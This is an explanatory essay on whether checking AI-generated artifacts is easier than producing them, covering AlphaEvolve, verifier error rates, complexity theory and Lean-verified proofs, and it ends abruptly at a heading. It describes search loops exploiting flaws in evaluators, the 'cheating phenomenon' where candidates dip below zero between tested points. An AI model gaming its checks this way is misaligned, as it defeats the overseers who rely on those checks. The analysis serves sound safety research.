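# Domains Where Checking a New Artifact Is as Hard as Producing It

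## What does it mean for checking to be easier than producing?

People have long vetted work they don't fully trust before using it. An editor reads a manuscript before printing it, and a regulator reviews a drug before pharmacies sell it. The producer is the person or system that makes something, and the checker is the person, program or procedure that decides whether to accept it. Researchers call the thing being checked an artifact, whether it is a proof, a program, a molecule, a plan or a policy.

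AI systems now produce artifacts that their own developers did not foresee, and a popular proposal for using such systems safely is to let them propose anything and accept only what passes a check. This proposal assumes that checking an artifact is easier than producing it. The assumption is clearly true of some artifacts and false of others, and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth have publicly disagreed about how far it holds in general. The question is difficult partly because "easier" can refer to several quantities, and the same artifact can be easier to check than to produce by one measure but harder by another.

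### Open-ended systems

The premise that checking is easier than producing matters most for open-ended systems, which keep producing artifacts that are new to their observers, with no fixed end point. The idea of open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field that builds digital analogues of evolution. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) described a tension between creativity and control in such systems, because the starting conditions are so far from the eventual products that predicting the products, or their safety, may be intractable.

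Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the idea a formal definition. An observer watches a system produce artifacts one after another. At time t the observer has a statistical model of the artifacts so far, and uses it to predict the artifact that will appear at a later time T. A loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how bad the prediction turns out to be. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

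- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Whatever the observer knows at time t, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Watching for longer makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it stays surprising but fails on learnability, because the old channels carry no information about the next one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, meets both conditions for a human player. During training it kept finding strategies that professionals would have thought unlikely but that beat them. People who studied its play got better, and later versions still beat them. Whether something meets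 the two conditions depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a stream of new aircraft designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them.

Neither condition involves checking. An artifact can be very hard to predict but trivial to check, as with a startling move in Go, where the final score determines who won. The case for vetting open-ended systems depends on this difference between predicting and checking.

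It also depends on how little inspecting the producer would achieve. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers normally define safety as the absence of known failures, and that nobody can list the failures of artifacts that lie beyond any prior design. They write R_t(A) for the harm an observer expects from artifact A, given the observer's model at time t, and call A acceptably safe if R_t(A) is at most some threshold ε. One artifact can fall under the threshold while a later one exceeds it, so a clean record may be weak evidence that the next product is safe. If nobody can certify the producer once and for all, the obvious fallback is to certify its products one at a time. But R_t relies on the observer's current model, and by the novelty condition that model does worse on some later artifacts. A checker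 that compares new artifacts with old ones will therefore tend to degrade as the system continues to run, while one that tests a property directly need not.

### AlphaEvolve and the generate-and-check loop

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, shows the vetting arrangement at its best (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function h that gives any candidate program one or more scores. The system builds a prompt from an earlier program in its database and a few others included as inspiration. Language models reply with edits. The system applies them, runs the new program through h, stores it with its scores, and repeats the process.

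For mathematical problems, h is usually short. Someone who wants the largest graph with a certain property writes a function that runs the candidate program, tests whether the resulting graph has the property, and returns its size. However many bad programs the language models generate, they waste only computing time, because programs that score badly drop out.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method from 1969 needs 49. In eleven dimensions, it fitted 593 non-overlapping unit spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record. Finding that arrangement took a long search, but a computer can easily confirm it by checking that each sphere touches the central one and that none of the roughly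 175,000 pairs overlap.

The argument for vetting then seems to generalise. Nobody has to predict what the language models will produce, understand why they produced it, or trust them. Since every artifact must pass the checker before it is used, a user with a reliable checker can tolerate any producer, even one that is "increasingly unpredictable by design", as Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems.

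This kind of checking requires a pause between producing and acting. Hughes and colleagues note that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts immediately in an environment, because nobody can vet its output first. Somebody must also write the evaluation function h before the search starts. AlphaEvolve is unusually well suited to this because its user knows in advance what kind of artifact will come out and what would make one better than another. A more fully open-ended system has no such fixed objective. If it moves from graphs to enzymes to trading strategies, somebody has to build a new checker each time, after seeing what the system produced.

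Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that relying on automatic evaluation puts tasks that need manual experiments out of scope. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), named materials science and drug discovery as areas the system could transform, provided a computer can verify the solution automatically. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty in those fields.

### What "easier" measures

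The usual reason for believing that checking is easier than producing is that producing involves search and checking does not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that a producer has to find something in a vast space of possibilities, while a checker looks at one candidate. The paper adds that the difference should be larger in creative work, where the producer must find something both good and new. The paper presents this argument as informal, and even in mathematics the general relation between finding and checking is unsettled, as the open P versus NP question shows.

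In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, and of tasks that are not. A Sudoku takes a while to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can check a filled grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Fully checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them again, because the checker has to read every digit that the producer read. A diet such as "eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it does a population any good would take years. Wei also mentions essays, where fact-checking every statement can take longer than the writing did.

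Some evidence suggests that language models face the same divide. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how well models solve tasks with how well they verify answers, and found two clusters of tasks. One cluster, which included Sudoku, was easier to verify. In the other, verifying an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

Wei's examples differ in at least five quantities, so one scale from easy to hard doesn't capture how they differ. The diet, for example, differs from the sum in more than the amount of work it takes.

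Most people who call checking easier have in mind the effort of a single check. A check can take a lot of effort and still be worthwhile. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate, because AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidates where its predecessor needed millions. Total compute still grows with the number of candidates, so a thousand such checks would take about 100,000 compute-hours.

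The work of building the checker is easier to overlook. Wei advises doing it in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a set of test cases lets a reader check code without working through it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a key helps. They had language models grade answers to hard mathematics questions and measured how well the grades agreed with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 unaided and 0.98 with the reference answer. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer.

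An answer key does not always make checking easier. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for any graph containing a cycle. Checking a submitted graph for a cycle is simple, but deciding whether it is the reference graph with its points relabelled can be much harder, and a different graph with a cycle would be just as correct. The larger difficulty for open-ended systems is that a key exists only if somebody has already solved the problem. Preparing a key is worthwhile when many candidates attempt the same known task, but a genuinely new artifact has none.

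Estimates of how long it takes to build a checker vary a lot. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the same system, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it towards valid solutions. These findings are compatible if, as seems likely, only the problems in the first study came with a clear quantity to maximise.

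Language models introduce their own errors when they write test suites. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to judge individual programs and also to write test suites for judging them. As judges, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines missed items with wrongly included ones. The suites they wrote in a single attempt accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, largely because the models invented requirements the task didn't state. Discarding every suite that rejected a program known to be correct reduced wrongful rejections to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the suites. This filter also requires a known correct program, so it can't be used to find the first one.

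The third quantity is how often the checker makes each of two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes a bad artifact, and a false rejection turns down a good one. The invented requirements in the test suites caused false rejections, which waste good work. False acceptances are the ones that matter for safety. A checker can lower one error rate while raising the other just by becoming stricter or laxer.

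The time a check takes is separate from the amount of work it requires. A hundred computers can finish a hundred hours of evaluation in about an hour if the work divides evenly, but the total computing work stays the same. Recruiting more people would not shorten the diet study in this way, because the participants would still have to age. Checkers often respond to long delays by using a surrogate measure, a quick measurement in place of the outcome that matters. Google did this when AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A simulator fed with historical workloads scored the candidate rules, and Google rolled out the best one after it also did well on recent data that had not been used to develop it. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.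 If the simulator had been wrong, Google would have found out only from the live system.

Finally, the check itself can do harm. Checking the bison and broccoli dish, for example, requires someone to eat it. In the data-centre case, the final check took place on Google's entire fleet, but the risk was tolerable because of a restriction that few artifacts have. Novikov and colleagues describe how the new rule could only rank machines that the existing scheduler had already found able to run the job. A bad ranking would have wasted capacity, but it could not have sent a job to a machine that was unable to run it.

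Wei draws from his examples five properties of a task that is easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can grade solutions as better or worse instead of just passing or failing them. From these he derives what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The properties cover the resources used per check, delay and error. They leave out the harm checking can do, and he addresses the work of building the checker only in his remarks on preparation. The list is reasonable for a law about training, where a wrong verdict slows progress a little, but too short for deciding what to release into the world.

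### Confirming, ranking and ruling out harm

The meaning of the premise also depends on the checker's job. That job may be to confirm that an artifact meets a specification (a precise statement of what the artifact must do or be), to rank candidates so that the better ones go forward, or to show that an artifact has no harmful property.

An approximate check can be good enough for ranking candidates. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that in domains without exact checks, selecting with an approximate judge raises the expected quality of the output but does not guarantee that any particular output is correct. That is enough to drive a search, so careful users of AlphaEvolve rank with one check and confirm with another. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the researchers wanted to prove a smaller upper bound on the exponent, which describes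 how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. During the search, each candidate program ran for about five hours on a graphics processor and returned a bound computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which has small rounding errors. For the final result, the researchers recomputed everything in exact fractions and rounded each logarithm in the safe direction, so numerical error could not invalidate the certified bound. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, likewise pair teams of AI agents with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that an artifact meets its specification.

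Confirmation gets harder when the specification covers every input. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, code that language models run constantly. During its search, the system compared each modified version with the original on random inputs. These tests caught many errors but could not show that the two versions always agree. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct on all possible inputs.

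Ruling out harm usually has this "for every" form too, often without a specification to check against. One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see that photos load and messages arrive, but an expert might look for weeks without settling whether the site leaks private messages to someone who sends it an odd request. To exclude harm, a checker has to search through inputs, circumstances and uses for one that goes wrong, whereas the producer only had to find one design that works. This undermines the usual argument for the premise, which depends on the checker not having to search.

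When the checker's job is to prevent harm, the number of harmful artifacts it misses can also matter more than their share. Suppose that one artifact in 1,000 is harmful and that the checker catches 95% of the harmful ones. Out of 100,000 artifacts, five harmful ones get through. That is about one in 20,000 of the artifacts accepted, which might be good enough for ordinary quality control. But if a single harmful artifact can cause a disaster, the count is what matters, and it keeps growing as an open-ended system produces more artifacts.

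### When good artifacts are rare

Confirming and ranking have a different numerical problem, which is worst when the producer is most exploratory. Even a checker that seems good can accept mostly bad artifacts. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and the checker passes 95% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad. Out of 100,000 candidates, it passes 95 of the 100 good ones and 999 of the 99,900 bad ones, so under 9% of the 1,094 accepted artifacts are good.

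Chen and colleagues give the general formula. If b is the share of candidates that are good, s the share of good candidates that pass and f the share of bad candidates that pass, then the share of accepted candidates that are good is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also small. If the checker passed every good candidate, raising s to 100%, the share in the example would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For a given b, the share depends almost entirely on the false acceptance rate. The table keeps s at 95%, and its middle column assumes that the checker passes 1% of bad candidates.

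| Good candidates | Share of accepted candidates that are good | False acceptance rate needed for that share to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 85 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 95,000 |

Each time good artifacts become ten times rarer, the checker must accept bad ones about a tenth as often to keep the same proportion of good artifacts among those it accepts. This is a serious obstacle for a human reviewer or a laboratory test with a 1% error rate, but not for the sphere arrangement, because a correct distance calculation has a false acceptance rate of practically zero.

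A second check can remove most of the remaining bad artifacts. If the 1,094 survivors go through another checker with the same error rates, about 90 good and 10 bad artifacts remain. This assumes that the two checkers err independently. A second checker that makes the same mistakes as the first would pass most of the 999 bad artifacts again. Two reviewers with the same training, or two simulators built on the same data, probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and it is hard to know where.

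All these figures also assume that bad candidates arise independently of the checker. A loop like AlphaEvolve's violates this assumption because it keeps whatever scores well and builds on it, so a bad candidate that exploits an error in h becomes the parent of the next generation. This is optimisation against the check, and it can make the false acceptance rate far higher than the rate measured on ordinary candidates. Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen and call it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a program cannot test infinitely many points, so the evaluator used a discrete approximation. This kind of evaluator can miss a function that dips below zero between the tested points. An ordinary candidate would seldom have its dips in just those places, but a search can find functions that do when they score better.

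## What do theorems about computation say about checking and producing?

It is easy to show that a function dips below zero between the tested points once somebody names a point where it does, but hard to rule out a dip when nobody has named one. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they take, has studied asymmetries like this since the 1970s. Its best-known conjecture, P ≠ NP, is probably true, but it supports a much narrower claim than the one people often cite it for, that checking is easier than producing.

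### 3-SAT and the classes P and NP

The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each either true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one alternative that holds. The problem is to decide whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

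A computer can check a proposed assignment by looking up three values in each clause, which takes at most 3m look-ups. To find an assignment by brute force, it may have to try all 2^n. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the check takes at most 1,200 look-ups. But there are about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

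P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem needs no certificate. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

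3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a computer can efficiently translate any problem in NP into it. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes another NP-complete problem. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Confirming a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all.

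The usual reasons for believing that P ≠ NP are informal. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) mentions that many people have failed to find a fast method for these problems, and that a fast method for one would solve all the others too. In November 2026 Anthropic released a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that concerns computations built from addition and multiplication. These may be much weaker than ordinary computations, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), so the result leaves open whether P ≠ NP.

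If P equaled NP, finding a solution would take at most polynomially more work than checking one, wherever checking is easy. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a computer could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. The practical consequences are less certain, because the algorithm might be too slow to use if P equals NP, and existing software might still solve most of the cases people care about if it doesn't.

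### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed something stronger than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). A stronger version covers clauses with more than three alternatives and states, roughly, that no algorithm does much better than brute force as the clauses get longer. In January 2026, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* still called the strong version "well-accepted".

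Both versions are false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the algorithm that OpenAI's AI found:

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

As n grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so the algorithm eventually runs faster than 2^(cn) for every positive c. Mathematicians write such a running time as 2^o(n). According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's Claude models found an algorithm of the same kind, with no human input, ten days before OpenAI's announcement.

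In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates that OpenAI's algorithm remains an exhaustive search until a formula reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm therefore brings no speed-up on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. It also doesn't help with every problem in NP. For example, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

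The refutation therefore narrows the gap between checking and finding but doesn't close it. Checking an assignment takes at most 3m look-ups, while the best guaranteed search still takes far more than polynomial time. The refutation also shows that the old estimate of the gap had little support. Researchers believed that finding was exponentially hard mainly because nobody had found a better method, and then two AI systems found one within weeks of each other.

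For vetting, though, the difficulty of checking an artifact matters more than the gap between checking and producing it. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would narrow that gap without making satisfying assignments any harder to check.

### Claims about every input

By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proof of P ≠ NP would show that some of these problems are hard to solve, but not that the artifacts people want to vet are easy to check. John Wentworth raised this objection against people who use P versus NP to argue that checking is generally easier than producing. The objection is hard to dispute logically, because their argument starts from problems selected for being easy to check.

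Claims of safety often fall outside that collection. The class co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. A single assignment that makes the formula false proves a "no", and anybody can check it. Nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would prove every "yes", and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

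"No input makes this program fail" has the same form. A tester who finds a crash can demonstrate it to anyone. If the program takes 100 yes-or-no inputs, a tester who has tried a million combinations without a crash has covered less than one in 10^24 of the possible combinations. The program may still have a regular structure that lets someone prove the claim for every input at once, as human experts did for AlphaEvolve's version of FlashAttention. The theory only gives reason to doubt that every true claim of this kind has a short proof.

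This makes P ≠ NP an odd argument for vetting. If P equalled NP, and the algorithm were fast enough to use, a checker could also settle co-NP claims efficiently, because a method for deciding whether a bad input exists also decides whether none does. If P ≠ NP, ruling out failures is hard in general, as is producing solutions to NP problems.

Some problems probably lie beyond both NP and co-NP, such as deciding whether a quantified formula is true. These formulas can alternate between "there is" and "for every", as in "there is a value of x₁ such that for every value of x₂ there is a value of x₃", and so on. A two-player game has the same structure, since a winning strategy needs a good reply to every move the opponent might make. The full strategy may be too long to check. If the game has 50 rounds and the opponent has two possible moves in each, the strategy has to cover about 10^15 sequences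 of moves. A checker can do better by questioning the producer over several rounds, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof.

Counting is another example. If someone claims that exactly 10^20 assignments satisfy a formula, showing a few of them does not confirm the number, and nobody knows of a short certificate that always would. The obvious method is to try every assignment and count the ones that satisfy the formula, but this is slow.

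### Properties that no program can decide

For some properties of programs, no checking method, however slow, always works. The best-known example is whether a program eventually halts.

Suppose a program H could take any program p and any input x and always correctly output whether p halts on x. We could then write a program D that takes a program p, uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and halting if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that it halts, and halts if H outputs that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

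Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour, except those that all programs have or that none have. Suppose some program G has a property that programs that never halt lack. For any program p and input x, we can write a program Q that first runs p on x, discards the result, and then behaves like G. If p halts on x, Q has the property. If p runs forever, Q never halts either, so it lacks the property. A program that could decide the property could therefore decide whether any program halts on any input, which is impossible. If programs that never halt do have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.

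These theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer about every program, but they allow a checker that answers correctly about many programs and declines to judge the rest. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study checkers that return either "true" or "don't know". They prove a version of Rice's theorem for these checkers, showing that one that never wrongly answers "true" about a program's input-output behaviour must sometimes answer "don't know" about a true statement, unless the statements are trivial. A checker that never accepts a bad program will therefore fail to accept some good ones, however much computing power it has.

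### When producing is easier than recognising

Wentworth used the halting problem to show that producing can be easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

Someone writing a program has an advantage over someone checking it, because the writer can stick to techniques they understand while the checker has to deal with whatever program they are given. Programmers experience a mild form of this when they find it easier to write code than to review a stranger's.

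The halting example has a weakness as a case against vetting, though. A program that prints a word and stops is also trivial to check, because any program without loops or recursive calls halts. A better counterexample would be an artifact that is easy to make but hard to recognise afterwards.

Products of two primes seem to be at least as hard to check as to produce. To make one about 2,000 bits long, a computer finds two 1,000-bit primes and multiplies them. It can find each prime quickly by testing random numbers, because roughly one in 700 numbers of that size is prime and primality tests run in polynomial time. A computer given only the product can quickly establish that it is not prime. But no publicly known method can efficiently tell whether an arbitrary number of this size has exactly two prime factors or more than two, short of factoring it. If the producer also supplies the two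 primes, checking is easy, because the checker can test that each one is prime and multiply them to confirm the product.

*Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns such examples into a general theory. It focuses on software testing, where testers need random inputs that meet some condition. The paper defines a generator as a program that reads random bits and outputs an item that meets the condition. Every such item must have some chance of appearing, though the chance may be tiny. The paper then compares how hard it is to generate these items with how hard it is to recognise them.

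Satisfiable formulas are easy to generate. The generator picks an assignment first, then writes random clauses that each contain at least one literal the assignment makes true. This process can produce every satisfiable formula. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, given only the formula, is NP-complete.

Hash collisions, by contrast, appear to be easier to check than to produce. A hash function turns a long input into a short string, and a collision is a pair of different inputs that give the same string. To check a proposed collision, a computer runs the function on both inputs and compares the results. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, as cryptographers assume, no efficient program can generate collisions for every hash function. Online security relies on this difficulty.

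| Item | Generating, with every such item possible | Recognising an arbitrary one without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of inputs with the same hash | Hard, if collision-resistant hash functions exist | Easy |
| Satisfiable formula | Easy | Believed hard |
| Product of two primes | Easy | No efficient method publicly known |
| Formula true under every assignment | Believed hard | Believed hard |
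| Program that halts | Possible, but not efficiently | Impossible in general |

The table's "believed hard" applies to a generator that must be able to produce every item in the set. A program that only ever writes "x is true or x is false" easily produces formulas that are true under every assignment. If a producer is limited to a small, well-understood part of the set, both producing and checking may be easy.

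Another of the paper's results supports the premise. A computer can check that an item meets two conditions by running one check after the other, but having an efficient generator for each condition doesn't guarantee an efficient way to produce items that meet both. Under standard assumptions, Yu and colleagues prove that no software library can build efficient generators piece by piece from conditions joined by "and". Real artifacts usually have to meet many conditions at once, which may be part of why producing them feels so much harder than checking them.

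The paper also proves that the set of items a polynomial-time program can generate is in NP. The proof uses the generator's random bits as a certificate, since a checker who has them can rerun the generator and see whether the same item comes out. So even when an item is hard to recognise on its own, an efficient producer could supply the random bits as evidence.

That helps with vetting only if we already know that everything the generator outputs is good. We have a proof of this for the program that builds formulas around an assignment, but not for a language model that writes software. Rerunning the model with the same random bits would confirm that it wrote the code, but would give no information about whether the code is safe.

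### Solving the problem afresh

A checker who has the producer's method for answering a yes-or-no question can ignore any evidence that comes with the answer, run the method again, and compare the results. Apart from the comparison, this takes as much work as producing the answer did. A natural reply to all the earlier examples is therefore that checking should never take more work than producing.

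The argument is valid for a fixed question that has one right answer. It does not conflict with the example of the two primes, because the producer had to produce any product of two primes, while the checker has to decide whether a particular number is such a product. Repeating the producer's task would only give the checker another number.

The same difficulty arises whenever a task has many good solutions. For example, the answer key may contain one graph with a cycle, while a correct answer gives a different one. The argument works only if the problem is defined well enough that a second solution helps determine whether the first is right.

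The checker must also be as capable as the producer. A person checking the work of an AI system that is better at the task cannot solve the problem afresh. They could have the system or a copy of it solve the problem again, but they would then be relying on what they wanted to check, and the copy might well repeat the original's mistake.

Even where both conditions hold, the argument gives only an upper limit on the work of checking. If every check means redoing the work, vetting doubles the total and the checker gains nothing from having a producer. People who propose letting an AI system generate freely and vetting the results hope that checking will take much less work than that.

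Cousot and colleagues compare two kinds of tool for studying programs. An analyser takes a program and returns an assertion about it, such as "the output never exceeds 5". A verifier takes a program and a proposed assertion and tries to confirm the assertion. An analyser can always be turned into an equally powerful verifier by running it and checking whether the assertion it returns implies the proposed one.

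A verifier can be turned into an analyser when the list of possible assertions is finite, because the analyser can try each assertion on the verifier and return the strongest one that passes. No general method of conversion exists for infinite lists. For example, the possible assertions might be "the output never exceeds k" for every whole number k, along with the empty statement "no bound claimed". An analyser could try k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but for some programs the verifier will never confirm any bound, and there is no general way to detect this and stop the search.

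This theorem supports the premise, and it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved conjecture. But it assumes that someone has already chosen a formal language of assertions and built a verifier for them. The verifier can't check whether "the output never exceeds 5" is the assertion that matters to the program's users.

### Choosing a fridge

Many real choices have no formal specification, so difficulty in checking them does not show that they lie outside NP. For example, someone who wants the best fridge for them, judged by their own long-term values, may find it hard to check whether a salesperson's recommendation is right.

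But complexity classes apply only to problems stated precisely enough for a computer to work on. Counting the satisfying assignments of a large formula may take longer than the age of the universe, but the method is easy to describe. Nobody can describe a computation that would give the right answer for the fridge, even with unlimited time.

If the buyer could write a function that took in a fridge's details and quickly returned a number for how good it would be for them, a computer could score every fridge in the shop and pick the one with the highest score. AlphaEvolve's users write such a function, the evaluation function h. The buyer doesn't have one, and may only find out that the noise matters after living with the fridge for a month.

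## How much work is left in checking a proof once a computer does it?

Unlike the fridge buyer, a mathematician can often supply a specification exact enough for a computer to check an artifact against it. The artifact is a proof, the specification is the theorem it should establish, and the checker is a program called a proof assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic both release their models' proofs in Lean, a proof assistant created by Leonardo de Moura. Lean can take minutes or hours to check a proof that no person could read in a decade. The work left for people is mostly confirming that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, which can be trivial or take a specialist days.

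### How Lean checks a proof

Programmers sort data into types, such as whole numbers or lists of words, and a compiler rejects a program that uses a word where a number belongs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type. In LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof that some x has a property is a particular x paired with a proof that it has the property.

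In Lean, an author writes the statement using new definitions or ones from Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics. The author then writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction". Lean runs the commands and assembles a proof term, a single object that spells out every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel checks each step of the term and whether the term's type is the statement. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

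Only the kernel has to be correct, because a correct kernel rejects any bad proof term, whether it comes from a buggy command or from millions of AI-written lines that nobody understands. The term is a certificate, and the work of checking it depends mainly on its length, not on how hard it was to find.

Every proof also depends on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat related objects as equal. Authors can add other axioms or mark gaps with the keyword "sorry", but Lean will list any that a theorem depends on. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's chat forum that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

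The marks in Lean's editor are weaker evidence than a careful check. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean putting blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The proof exploited a fault in a function that cuts up text, not a fault in the kernel.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the zeta function lies on a single line in the complex plane. The function encodes the prime numbers, and the conjecture gives the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted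 of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct, so the Riemann hypothesis is proved.

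The statement was the easy part to vet. Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it carefully. It takes one line, which in ordinary notation is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that con-leche, an independently written kernel, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another kernel, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. A person reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to read 250,000 pages.

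On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check by the next day, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it. The theorem statements were word for word the same as in the first version, so nobody had to vet them again.

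This proof is a strong example of one that is easier to check than to produce. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for months, and other people confirmed it in a day without having to trust either of them. The hypothesis also concerns infinitely many zeros, so testing individual zeros could not have proved it. Although complexity theory does not guarantee a manageable certificate for a claim about every case, this claim has one.

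### Bugs in the kernel

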